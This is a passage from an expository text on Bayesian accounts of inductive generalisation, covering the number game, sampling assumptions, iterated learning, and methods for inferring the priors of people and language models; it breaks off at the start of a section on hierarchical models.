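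The model accounted for 91% of the variance in people's average ratings. Tenenbaum also tested two simpler versions. One dropped the size principle and only checked whether each hypothesis fitted the examples, which reduced the figure to 74%. The other kept the size principle but predicted from the single hypothesis with the highest likelihood, which reduced it to 47%. That version generalises too little from one example, such as 16, because the smallest hypothesis containing 16 is the interval containing only 16.

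In a similar experiment, people learned invented words from photographs. After seeing one toy animal called a "blicket", they extended the word to other objects in a graded way. When the examples were three dalmatians, they mostly restricted the word to dalmatians. The corresponding Bayesian model had an R² of 0.98. These results are impressive for such a simple model, but the number experiment had only eight participants and a few carefully chosen sets of examples, and Tenenbaum treated λ and σ as adjustable.

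### What people assume about sampling

The size principle depends on how the learner thinks the examples arose. Suppose someone, rather than the program, picks a number at random from 1 to 100, tests it on the program, and reports that the program accepts it. The chance of picking 16 is 1/100 whether the program accepts powers of two or all even numbers, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and it stays at 1 however many powers of two are picked and accepted. Psychologists call this assumption weak sampling, and the assumption that examples are drawn from the concept itself strong sampling.

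The difference matters for children learning words, who mostly hear correct uses. Under weak sampling, hearing "dog" applied to more dogs doesn't help a child tell whether the word means "dog" or "mammal". Under strong sampling it does, because if the word meant "mammal", hearing it applied only to dogs, and never to cats or horses, would become less likely with each example.

Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, proposed a family of assumptions between these extremes. A learner treats each example as strongly sampled with probability θ and weakly sampled otherwise. For the number game, the probability of an example x that belongs to h is then

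P(x | h) = (1 − θ)/100 + θ/|h|.

A learner might reasonably choose an intermediate θ if some of the examples seem to repeat one another. Their illustration is someone who is learning how strong beer is and happens to try several similar Australian lagers. The next table shows how θ changes the likelihood ratio between "powers of two" and "even numbers".

| θ | Ratio after 16 | Ratio after 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
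|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak sampling) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 141 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 1,200 |
| 1 (strong sampling) | 8.3 | 4,800 |

To find out what people assume, Navarro and his co-authors gave 22 students three problems about quantities on a continuous scale, such as the temperatures at which a bacterium can survive. The students saw a few temperatures where it was known to survive and judged how likely it was to survive at 24 others. They judged the same 24 again after seeing more examples, and a third time after seeing still more. If θ is above zero, people should become less willing to generalise beyond the observed range as examples accumulate inside it. On average they did, but only slightly. Where the nearest edge of the range stayed the same, the probabilities they gave fell by 2.3 percentage points from one sample to the next. In a second experiment, with 20 people, the fall was 3.0 points.

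The averages hid large differences between people. Some participants behaved as if θ were 0, some as if it were 1, and most fell in between. The best-fitting values also varied with the problem. In the first experiment, they were mostly low for two problems and higher for the third, which was about when an animal forages.

These estimates required several samples per person because a prior and a sampling assumption can affect answers in the same way. Someone who generalises narrowly may expect small regions, or may have a high θ. Navarro and colleagues describe two participants who gave similar answers after three temperatures. The second had a higher θ than the first (0.47 against 0.02) but also expected larger regions, which offset the difference. Their answers diverged as more examples arrived. Two other participants both had a θ of 1 but began with different priors. Their answers differed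 greatly after one example and then grew closer. With only the first set of answers, a researcher could not have separated the participants' priors from their values of θ.

Telling people how the examples arose may not be enough to change the sampling assumption they make. In the second experiment, some participants read that a local guide had given them delicious fruit, which implies strong sampling, and others read that they had gathered fruit more or less at random. The story had no detectable effect on θ. The groups had only eight and twelve people and the hint was fairly subtle, so the result does not establish that people ignore sampling, but it does mean that a modeller cannot safely assume participants share the experimenter's sampling assumption.

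### Language models in the number game

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, gave GPT-4 the examples from Tenenbaum's experiment and measured the probability that it would answer "yes" for each test number. Its judgements clearly differed from people's. That doesn't make them wrong, because there is no correct answer to whether a program that accepts 60 also accepts 30.

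Later comparisons have used a larger dataset of human answers from Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016). It covers 255 sets of one to four examples, with yes-or-no judgements from at least nine people for each number tested. The sets come from 79 concepts, including unusual ones such as numbers of the form 2ⁿ + 1.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the same 255 sets to OpenAI's o1-mini. For each set they asked about every number from 1 to 100, and they repeated the procedure ten times. They then fitted a version of Tenenbaum's model, with an allowance for random answers, to o1-mini's answers and to people's. The best-fitting λ, the total prior probability of the mathematical rules, was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, leaving no prior probability for intervals in o1-mini's case.

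The learners differed most when they saw only one example. People accepted some numbers near the example and some that shared a mathematical property with it. For most single examples, o1-mini accepted almost nothing but the example itself. Its answers came closer to the Bayesian model's as it saw more examples, and with four examples they were about as close as people's.

Bazigaran and Sohn compared several versions of the Bayesian model. The table gives the average divergence between each version's predictions and the learners' answers, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they are completely different.

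| Version of the model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with λ = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Fitted λ and random answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version that fits o1-mini best ignores the prior and uses only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. After one example, this is the interval that contains just that number, so the version predicts no generalisation. But if λ were really 1, that interval would have no probability. The fitted λ therefore summarises o1-mini's behaviour poorly, at least after one example. o1-mini may also have taken the question to be whether a number was among those shown, which would produce the same answers without any preference between rules and intervals.

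Removing the size principle hardly worsened the fit to people's answers, and the model without it fit slightly better than the original model with λ = 0.5. The size principle had clearly improved the fit for Tenenbaum's eight participants. The weaker effect here would be expected if many people treat examples as less informative than random draws from the concept, as Navarro and colleagues found.

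Bazigaran and Sohn also tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B, and found that they generalised less systematically than o1-mini. DeepSeek-V3 largely failed to generalise beyond the examples, while LLaMA-3-8B sometimes accepted nearly every number. All of these models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about later ones.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 258 psychology experiments that researchers can give to both people and AI systems, provides some evidence about newer models. One of its examples comes from Bigelow and Piantadosi's data. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only two of eleven people (18%) thought the program was likely to produce 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, and the reason they gave was a mathematical rule, that all the numbers were odd. These models clearly do generalise from three examples.

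This looks like o1-mini's preference for rules, but the case is weak evidence of a general tendency. Wu and colleagues chose it because the models' answers differed greatly from people's, and they describe such cases as illustrative. They also found that a model's answers vary much less across repeated runs than different people's answers do, so ten identical answers do not mean that the model considered no alternative.

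The predictions of Tenenbaum's original model would have differed from people's answers here too. If the program produces odd numbers, 41 fits. If it produces numbers in an interval, the interval must include 15 through 39, and many such intervals also include 41. With σ = 10, the intervals alone give 41 a probability of about 0.73, so the full model's probability is at least that high for any λ. Wu and colleagues suggest that people were partly thinking of numbers in the teens and thirties. That hypothesis would exclude 41, but it is neither an interval nor one of Tenenbaum's mathematical rules, so the model could not represent it for any λ.

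### Learning the missing structure from human answers

Fitting a Bayesian model to human answers can show what the model leaves out. Ellis did this with a much larger hypothesis space of rules written in English. Given the examples, a language model generates up to 100 rules, such as "powers of two", and Bayes' rule weights each one by a prior and a likelihood that includes the size principle. The prior depends on 384 features of a rule's wording, with weights fitted to human ratings. The model's predictions were very close to the ratings that Ellis had kept out of the fitting. Writing the rules in Python instead of English made the predictions considerably worse, even with a fitted prior. Part of the inductive bias therefore came from the language of the hypotheses, just as part of the bias in Solomonoff's prior comes from the choice of programming language.

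Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, started from Tenenbaum's Bayesian model and trained a network on human answers that could change the prior, the likelihood or the way the two were combined. They first drew 100,000 sets of examples from the Bayesian model and trained a neural network with about 30 million weights to make the same predictions (distillation). After this stage, the network's predictions correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.997. They then continued training on human answers to 178 of Bigelow and Piantadosi's sets, used 26 more to decide when to stop, and tested the network on the other 51.

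The researchers also refitted the Bayesian model in two ways. In one, they adjusted only the prior, with a separate probability for each of 5,084 hypotheses. In the other, they also let each hypothesis have its own probability for every number, which meant fitting 518,569 parameters. The next table compares the models' predictions with the share of people who said yes, for the 51 sets held out from all the models.

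| Model | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Bayesian model with refitted prior | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model with refitted prior and likelihood | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Network trained only to copy the Bayesian model | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network trained only on human answers | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network trained on both | 0.81 | 0.153 |

The original model does much worse here than in Tenenbaum's experiment. Its correlation of 0.66 corresponds to an R² of about 0.44, compared with 0.91 for his eight participants. The tasks differed, since his participants gave ratings and participants here gave yes-or-no answers. The larger dataset also covers many more kinds of example, and a prior that fits a few well-chosen sets may not fit the rest.

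Both stages of training mattered for the hybrid network. Without the Bayesian stage, 178 sets were too few for it to learn which numbers people would prefer, and with that stage alone, it did only as well as the model it was trained to copy.

The original model makes one kind of mistake on the set {66, 78}. It gives "multiples of six" a posterior of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. The prior gives the two rules equal probability, so the difference comes from the size principle. There are 16 multiples of six and 50 even numbers, which gives a likelihood ratio of (50/16)², or about 10. People mostly overlooked the "multiples of six" rule or found it unconvincing, and their answers fitted "even numbers" better. The tuned network's answers resembled a mixture in which "even numbers" had a weight of 0.46.

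A different prior could correct this part of the mistake. If people think "even numbers" ten times as probable as "multiples of six" before seeing any examples, the two rules will be about equally probable after 66 and 78. A learner who assumes weak sampling would reach the same result with the original prior. This is another case in which different combinations of prior and likelihood predict the same behaviour.

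But the tuned network also gave some weight to "numbers ending in 6", which includes 66 but not 78. In the original model, a hypothesis that excludes any example has a likelihood of zero and therefore a posterior of zero, so changing the prior alone could never reproduce this pattern. The same happened with {8, 80, 48}. The original model gave "multiples of eight" a posterior of 0.89, while the tuned network's answers fitted a mixture of that rule, even numbers, and numbers ending in 8, which do not include 80.

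The refitted Bayesian models show that this problem extends beyond a few sets. Adjusting thousands of prior probabilities raised the correlation by only 0.01, while adjusting the likelihood as well raised it by 0.12. A wrong prior therefore cannot fully explain the original model's errors, at least if the hypotheses and the rest of the model stay as Tenenbaum defined them. A prior over a richer set of hypotheses might still do better. For example, that set could include "numbers ending in 6 or 8", which contains both 66 and 78. Tenenbaum's rules cover only one final digit at a time, and refitting their probabilities cannot add this hypothesis.

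The large gain from refitting the likelihood may come from representing people's different assumptions about sampling, or from changing what the hypotheses mean. Refitting gives each hypothesis its own probability for every number, so "even numbers" could become "mostly even numbers, especially small ones". Lake and colleagues do not separate these effects.

They used the same two-stage training on other tasks, with similar results. In one, people worked out which coloured shapes an invented word described, and some of the rules were as complicated as "the largest blue object in the set". Training on human answers shifted the network towards simpler rules, such as "blue". The correlation rose only from 0.87 to 0.88, but the network also gave the actual answers a much higher probability. In another task, people learned to translate invented words into sequences of colours. A tendency to turn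 each word into exactly one colour accounted for 24% of people's errors, 10% of the errors of the network that only copied the Bayesian model, and 44% of the errors of the network tuned on human answers.

A tuned network predicts people better but no longer has a separate prior and likelihood that a researcher can read. To interpret it, Lake and colleagues look for a small mixture of the original hypotheses that gives similar answers. For the number game, this suggests that people give more weight to even numbers, odd numbers and final digits than Tenenbaum's model does, and less to powers and multiples. The method can miss hypotheses that were not in the original list. The tuned network also misses some patterns in people's answers, such as their tendency to accept all the numbers in the eighties after seeing 8, 80 and 48.

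## Iterated learning: feeding a learner's answers back to reveal its prior

To estimate a prior from the number game, a researcher must first list the possible hypotheses, but people may use others. Iterated learning doesn't require such a list. The researcher uses each answer to generate the data for the next question, and under certain assumptions the distribution of answers converges to the learner's prior. One of the clearest tests of the method came from a dispute about how people predict everyday quantities.

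### Predictions from a single number

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, consider how to guess the total life span of a man who is now 60. Write t for his present age and T for his age at death. If one is equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life, the likelihood of meeting him at age t is 1/T when T is at least t, and zero otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for T is then proportional to

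P(T) / T, for T ≥ t.

The man's age rules out lifespans shorter than that age and slightly favours lives that end soon. The rest of the prediction comes from the prior, P(T). With a lot of data, the likelihood would dominate the prior, so predictions from a single number are especially informative about priors.

Excluding infant deaths, human life spans roughly follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. A good guess for a man's total life span T is the median of the posterior, the value that T is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. With this prior, the median is about 76 for a man of 60 and about 101 for a man of 96.

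Other quantities require different rules. Film takings follow a power law, with most films earning little and a few earning enormous sums. If P(T) is proportional to T^(−γ), the posterior probability that the total exceeds x is (t/x)^γ, which equals one half when x = 2^(1/γ) × t. The best guess is therefore a fixed multiple of the figure so far. For films the multiple is about 1.5, so a film that has taken $40 million should end up near $60 million. This rule doesn't suit lifespans, because it would predict that a 10-year-old will die at 15 and a 75-year-old at 112.

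The reigns of pharaohs roughly follow an Erlang distribution, in which P(T) is proportional to T × exp(−T/β). The best guess is then t + β ln 2, which adds the same number of years whatever t is. A researcher can therefore learn the form of someone's prior from how their guesses change with t.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 350 undergraduates for predictions about everyday quantities. Each student made one prediction about each of five quantities, based on one of five possible values. The researchers compared the median predictions with best guesses calculated from real records. They could not distinguish the two for life spans, film takings, film run times, the lengths of poems and terms in the US House of Representatives. The results also rule out a single all-purpose prior proportional to 1/T, under which the best guess is always double the given value, so that a man of 60 would be expected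 to live to 120.

The students overestimated how long pharaohs reigned, but their guesses had the right form. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years, which implies a β of 17.9, while the true value is about 9.3. For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, the true distribution gives a best guess of 17.5 years in total, and the students' belief gives 23.4. With this mistaken belief as the prior, Bayes' rule predicted the original guesses well.

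### Individuals or crowds

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei pointed out in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* that the close match to real distributions appeared only in the group's answers. Each student had made one prediction about each quantity. Perhaps no student knew how life spans are distributed, and each remembered only a couple of cases.

An alternative model, MinK, assumes that a person remembers k cases, discards those smaller than the current value t, and answers with the smallest that remains. Someone who remembers deaths at 40, 80 and 84 would predict that a man of 50 will die at 80. If every remembered case is smaller than t, the person guesses a fixed proportion above t. With only two cases per person, MinK fitted the group's answers better than the Bayesian model did. If different people remember different cases drawn from the true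 distribution, their combined answers can reflect that distribution even though none of them knows it.

Asking each person many questions might settle the matter, but MinK is hard to fit to individuals because its predictions depend on which cases a person remembers, and the researcher does not know these. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, avoided this problem by making each question depend on the previous answer. If someone predicted that a man would die at 89, the next question about life spans gave an age drawn at random from the range up to 89.

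Under this procedure, someone who relies on a few fixed cases must end up giving the same answer every time. Suppose a person remembers deaths at 70 and 89. Asked about a man of 83, they answer 89, and they keep answering 89 until the random age is 70 or less. Then they answer 70, and because every later age is at most 70, they never give another answer. A Bayesian who draws each answer at random from the posterior would keep giving varied answers, and the distribution of those answers would approach the prior.

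### Why the answers converge on the prior

Iterated learning began as a model of how languages change. Each learner hears sentences from the previous learner, works out a language that could have produced them, and produces sentences for the next learner. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved what happens in the long run if the learners are Bayesian.

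Assume that all the learners share the same hypotheses, prior and likelihood. Each learner receives data d, draws a hypothesis at random according to the posterior P(h | d), and generates data from that hypothesis for the next learner. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that, at some point in the chain, the probability that a learner holds each hypothesis h equals its prior, P(h).
2. The probability that this learner passes on data d is Σ P(d | h) × P(h), summed over hypotheses. This is P(d), the denominator of Bayes' rule.
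3. The next learner chooses h with probability Σ P(h | d) × P(d), summed over all possible data. By Bayes' rule, each term equals P(d | h) × P(h). The probabilities P(d | h) add up to one over all possible data, so the sum is P(h).
4. Therefore, once the hypotheses follow the prior, they continue to follow it.
5. Each learner's choice depends on earlier learners only through the hypothesis of the one immediately before, so the hypotheses form a Markov chain. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not return to its hypotheses only at fixed intervals, then a standard theorem says that it has just one stable distribution and approaches it from any starting point.
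6. Therefore, the probability that a learner far along the chain holds h is close to P(h), whatever data the first learner received.

Statisticians call this kind of procedure Gibbs sampling. A Gibbs sampler draws from a joint distribution of several variables by repeatedly redrawing each one given the current values of the others. Here the variables are the hypothesis and the data.

The two bags from earlier, with 80% red balls in A and 20% in B, provide a small example. Suppose that every learner gives A a prior of 0.1, sees one ball, chooses a bag by sampling from its posterior, and draws a ball from that bag for the next learner to see. A learner chooses A with probability 0.25 if the previous learner chose A, and with probability 0.083 if the previous learner chose B. If the first learner chooses A, the probability of A is 0.25 after one step, 0.126 after two and 0.104 after three, and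 it approaches the prior of 0.1.

If the learners pass on ten balls instead of one, the probability of A takes 57 steps rather than three to come within 0.01 of the prior. Ten balls usually reveal which bag the previous learner chose, so the next learner usually chooses it too. An experimenter can therefore reveal a prior faster by giving each learner less information.

The chain can also fail to converge. If bag A held only red balls and bag B only white ones, a single ball would identify the bag, and every learner would choose the same bag as the first. Griffiths and Kalish use the term "sink" for a hypothesis that the chain never leaves once it reaches it. A chain with several sinks ends in one of them, and its starting point affects which one.

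### Learners that choose the most probable hypothesis

The proof requires learners to sample from their posteriors. If they always choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome also depends on how much data they pass on. With one ball and a prior of 0.1 on A, the posterior for A after a red ball is only 0.31, so every learner chooses B and the long-run probability of A is 0 instead of 0.1. That probability is about 0.016 with three balls and 0.16 with ten.

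Griffiths and Kalish show that this version corresponds to a variant of expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between filling in unknown data and choosing the hypothesis that best explains them. The prior still affects the result, but one can't read it directly from the chain.

This matters for explaining why human languages share certain features. Researchers had suggested that regular languages survive because learners hear only a limited number of sentences, and regular languages are easier to learn from few examples. The number of sentences can affect which languages survive if learners choose the most probable language, but if they sample instead, it affects only how quickly the chain converges.

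Iterated learning has a similar effect when each learner is a neural network trained on the previous network's outputs. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, analysed networks that start from small weights and stop training early. Suppose that training a network with one layer of weights moves an association 90% of the way from its starting value to its target. The next network trains on the result, so it covers 90% of a shorter distance. The tenth network gets only 35% of the way to the original target, and the fiftieth about 0.5%. The influence of the data fades and the weights return to their initial values, which the researchers compare to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. In deeper networks, repeated learning can remove irregular parts of a language while keeping regular ones.

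### Tests with people

Lewandowsky and his co-authors gave 35 people eight chains of 20 questions each, about the quantities Griffiths and Tenenbaum had used, except terms in the House of Representatives. They mixed the chains at random, so a question about a poem might follow one about a cake. Within four questions, answers no longer differed detectably between people who had started from different figures.

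The researchers then used the last ten answers in each chain to compare the Bayesian model with MinK. For each person, they calculated how steeply the predictions rose with the figure in the question. MinK with two cases predicts a slope of zero for most people. They also compared the overall distribution of answers with each model's prediction. The table omits waiting times and marriages because the researchers had no suitable records for them.

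| Quantity | Average slope | People with a slope of zero or less | Error of the Bayesian model | Error of MinK with two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings ($ million) | 0.86 | 1 of 35 | 34.6 | 125.2 |
| Poem lengths (lines) | 0.65 | 3 of 35 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Life spans (years) | 0.22 | 9 of 35 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Reigns of pharaohs (years) | 0.82 | 3 of 35 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Film run times (minutes) | 0.13 | 16 of 35 | 10.7 | 18.6 |
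| Cake baking times (minutes) | 0.22 | 5 of 35 | 7.0 | 10.9 |

The slopes are strong evidence against the idea that each person relies on two fixed cases. They are low for life spans and film run times, but the Bayesian model predicts this too, because with a Gaussian prior the best guess hardly changes until the figure approaches the mean. The overall distributions are less decisive, since MinK fitted them slightly better for poems and life spans.

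The results do not rule out one kind of model based on remembered cases, in which a person has a large store of cases and recalls a few afresh for each question, favouring those that make the figure in the question more likely. Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that their experiment could not distinguish this from sampling from an exact posterior. They also acknowledge that they could not observe people's priors separately from the way people chose their answers. Another prior combined with another way of answering might produce the same results, although the match to real distributions makes the simpler account more plausible.

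In other experiments, researchers had no real distribution for comparison and relied on what people find easy to learn. Griffiths describes one in which people learned how one quantity depends on another. Each person saw pairs of values and then predicted the second value for a series of first values. These predictions became the next person's examples. Each of the 32 chains had nine people and began with a rising straight line, a falling line, a curve or random pairs. By the end, 28 chains were producing rising straight lines, and most of the others falling ones.

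This result agrees with earlier findings that people learn rising straight lines most easily, and it is good evidence that people strongly expect such lines. But 28 out of 32 is not a precise estimate of the prior, because nine steps may be too few for a chain to leave a falling line, which people can learn and pass on fairly accurately.

In the category-learning version, each participant's answers were fed back to the same participant. The eight possible objects varied in three features, each with two values, such as large or small. The categories came from a 1961 study by Roger Shepard and colleagues, who had sorted them into six types by logical structure and found a consistent order of difficulty. In the easiest type, one feature decides membership, as in "all the large objects". Participants saw some members of a category and chose the structure they thought most likely. The experimenters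 then used that choice to generate the next set of examples. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that the structures people learn most easily soon dominated the chains.

In the mixed chains in the study of everyday quantities, the same people, in the same session, settled into quite different distributions for films, poems and pharaohs. This makes it less plausible that people in these experiments simply grew tired and drifted towards easy answers.

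Griffiths thinks the main advantage of iterated learning is that a researcher need not specify the form of the prior. The experiment on straight lines, for example, did not need a formula for the probability of every possible function. The researcher still has to generate data from each answer, and the theorem applies only if learners assume that the data are generated that way. If they assume weak sampling while the researcher uses strong sampling, the chain may not converge on their prior.

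### Iterated learning with GPT-4

Earlier machine learning research had used iterated learning to train networks. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied it to in-context learning by leaving the weights fixed and putting each answer's data into a new prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps each with GPT-4. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to 1 so that GPT-4 sampled from its own probabilities.

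For life spans, each prompt gave a man's current age and asked for the age he would reach. The researchers then drew the age for the next prompt at random from the range up to that answer. They did the same with the other five quantities in the table above. The most common values in GPT-4's answers matched those in people's, though the full distributions sometimes differed. GPT-4's answers about pharaohs were closer to the historical record than people's were. The researchers compared the distributions by eye because the data from people were available only as graphs.

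Another experiment concerned beliefs about causes. GPT-4 was told how many of 16 DNA fragments had an active gene when a certain protein was absent, and how many of 16 did when it was present. It then estimated the strength of the background causes, w₀, and of the protein, w₁. If the protein promotes activity, the gene is active with probability 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁) when the protein is present. The final estimates again looked similar to people's.

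The researchers checked this prior against GPT-4's answers to new questions with other numbers of fragments. When the protein promoted activity, a Bayesian model with the prior from the chains had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers and a typical error of 0.19, compared with 0.85 and 0.21 for a flat prior. When the protein prevented activity, using the prior from the chains instead of the flat one raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.79, but also raised the error slightly, from 0.26 to 0.27. The check is valuable because it tests the prior on answers from outside the chains, but the improvement is small.

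In another experiment, researchers told GPT-4 how many of ten coin tosses had landed heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 more. They converted its prediction into a probability of heads and used that to simulate ten new tosses for the next step. By the twelfth step, most of the predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1, forming a U-shaped distribution like the one found in earlier experiments with people. If this distribution reflects GPT-4's prior, GPT-4 expected most coins to land almost always heads or almost always tails.

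Zhu and Griffiths say their key assumption is that a language model's answers are approximately samples from a posterior. They cite work that describes in-context learning as Bayesian inference, but this is at best approximately true of real models.

### A false prior

The coin result has another possible explanation. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, consider a learner that only repeats the observed frequency. After 7 heads in 10 tosses it predicts 70 in 100, and after 3 in 10 it predicts 30. It never samples from a posterior, but its chain also ends at 0 or 1:

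1. Let N be the number of tosses in each prompt and ω the number of heads. The learner's estimate of the probability of heads is ω/N.
2. The experimenter simulates N new tosses with that probability. On average they contain N × ω/N = ω heads, so the expected number of heads never changes.
3. Chance moves the actual number up or down at each step. If it reaches 0, the learner predicts no heads, and every later toss lands tails. If it reaches N, every later toss lands heads.
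4. The chain therefore ends at 0 or N. The expected number of heads at the end is N times the probability of ending at N, and it must equal the starting number, ω₀.
5. Therefore, the chain ends at N with probability ω₀/N and at 0 with probability 1 − ω₀/N.

Starting from 5 heads in 10, half of the chains end with all heads and half with all tails. Starting from 3 heads, 30% end with all heads. A researcher who assumed the learner was sampling would report a U-shaped prior, although the U shape came from the experimenter's starting point and the random tosses.

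Much of this drift happens within 12 steps. If p is the learner's estimate and N is the number of tosses at each step, the average of p(1 − p) across chains is multiplied by 1 − 1/N at each step. With ten tosses, it falls to 28% of its original value after 12 steps. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If they used these equally often, a learner that repeats frequencies would eventually end at 0 about half the time and at 1 about half the time.

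A temperature of 1 does not rule out this explanation. A model that samples from its own probabilities can still give nearly the same answer every time if it assigns almost all of the probability to one answer.

Cui and Yu propose starting the chains from different numbers of heads. A learner that samples from its posterior should end with the same distribution each time, while one that repeats frequencies should end at 1 more often when it starts with more heads. They tested six language models from 2024, with starting points from 0 to 10 heads in 10 tosses.

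| Model | Results of the coin chains |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Ended at 0 or 1, with the share at 1 close to ω₀/N |
| GPT-4o | Ended almost always at 1, from every start |
| Gemma 2 2B | Similar to GPT-4o, but avoided 1 instead of 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Settled into a hump around 0.5, from every start |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Settled into a distribution concentrated at low values, from every start |

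GPT-4o tended not to predict zero heads, so its chains could leave 0 but not 1. A small bias against that answer, repeated many times, is enough to explain the result, so the result does not show that GPT-4o has a prior that nearly every coin will land heads.

On life spans, all six models settled into similar distributions from every starting point. The likelihood of the man's present age t, given a total life span T, is 1/T, which is largest when T equals t. A model that maximized this likelihood would predict that he dies at once, and none of the models did. The same model can therefore repeat the data in one task and rely on other knowledge in another.

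These results cast doubt on the U-shaped prior for coins but do not refute it, because Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4 itself. Their test can also mislead in both directions. Suppose a learner samples from its posterior and has a Beta(0.005, 0.005) prior, which puts nearly all its probability very close to 0 and 1. After ten tails in ten tosses, it produces data with at least one head only about once in 280 steps. Its chains would depend on their starting points for hundreds of steps, so the test would wrongly suggest that it was not sampling.

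A learner can also pass the test without revealing its true prior. Suppose it has a flat prior and always reports its best estimate, (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. With ten tosses per step, its answers settle into a hump around 0.5 from any start, with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the flat prior. The humps that Cui and Yu found for the two Claude models may therefore be narrower than the models' priors. Cui and Yu acknowledge that some deterministic learners may reach the same distribution from every start, but they take this as a sign of a specific prior. They may well be right, though the distribution in the chain need not equal that prior.

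### Inferring a prior from answer probabilities

Researchers can read the probability that an open language model assigns to each possible answer without sampling any answers. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) uses these probabilities directly, so it needs neither a chain nor the assumption that a model's answers are samples from a posterior.

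They divide each answer's probability by that of a reference answer and take the logarithm. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so on a logarithmic scale it adds them. They therefore model the result for prompt i as

yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise,

where u represents a prior shared by all the prompts and δᵢ represents the evidence in prompt i. They then estimate u, with a Gaussian prior of their own that pulls the estimate slightly towards equal probabilities.

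Their experiments used prompts that contain no evidence favoring any answer, so δᵢ is zero. Apart from the slight pull, u is then the average of the logarithms. For example, if a model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, with B as the only alternative, the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of 3 to 1, or a prior of 0.75 for A.

The first experiment used a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet, from 0 to 25. The researchers showed three models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Nothing in a random string favours any shift, but all three models had clear preferences. Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 4B favoured a few small shifts. The 4B model strongly preferred one shift, which the researchers suggest may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher's shift of three. Llama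 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely, with more on large shifts.

The second experiment used BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social bias. The researchers selected questions whose text does not give enough information to answer them. A question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which is forgetful. One answer fits a stereotype, another goes against it, and the third, correct answer is that one cannot tell. The researchers estimated a separate prior over these three answers for each of six topics, including age, religion and disability.

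BBQ normally summarises a model's answers with one score, which for questions of this kind is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share that go against the stereotype. Very different models can have the same score. A model that gives the stereotyped answer 50% of the time, the answer against the stereotype 30% and "unknown" 20% scores 0.2, and so does a model that says "unknown" 80% of the time and gives the stereotyped answer the other 20%.

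The inferred priors distinguish such cases. Gemma 3 4B had similar positive scores for disability and religion, but on disability it gave little probability to "unknown" and a good deal to both other answers. On religion, it gave most of its probability to "unknown", and the rest leaned towards the stereotype. Gemma 3 1B often split its probability fairly evenly between the stereotyped answer and its opposite, which produces a score near zero even though the model is guessing about people without evidence.

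Cheng and colleagues caution that the prior is meant to summarise a model's behaviour, not to be an object stored inside the model. They do not assume that the model uses Bayes' rule. The narrow intervals around their estimates show only that they measured the average preference precisely for these prompts. A stronger test would combine the inferred prior with evidence, which their experiments left out, and predict the answers to prompts containing that evidence. *AutoElicit* reports inconsistent results from a comparable check on priors inferred from language models' predictions.

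## How a learner can acquire its prior

A learner that has seen some tosses of a coin can use its posterior as the prior for that coin's later tosses. But people also learn things from one coin, word or language that help them with another. A hierarchical Bayesian model describes this with a prior for each task and a higher-level probability distribution over possible priors, which the learner updates as it encounters more tasks.

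### Bags of marbles

The standard example of learning a prior comes from Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. Then they draw a single black marble from a new bag. One marble would normally reveal little about the rest of a bag, but after seeing the earlier bags, they can reasonably conclude that this one holds only black marbles. Goodman called the belief that each bag is uniform in colour an overhypothesis.

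Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, use the term for any abstract knowledge that sets up the hypotheses at a more concrete level. Their model of the marbles has three levels:

- Each bag has its own proportion of black marbles.
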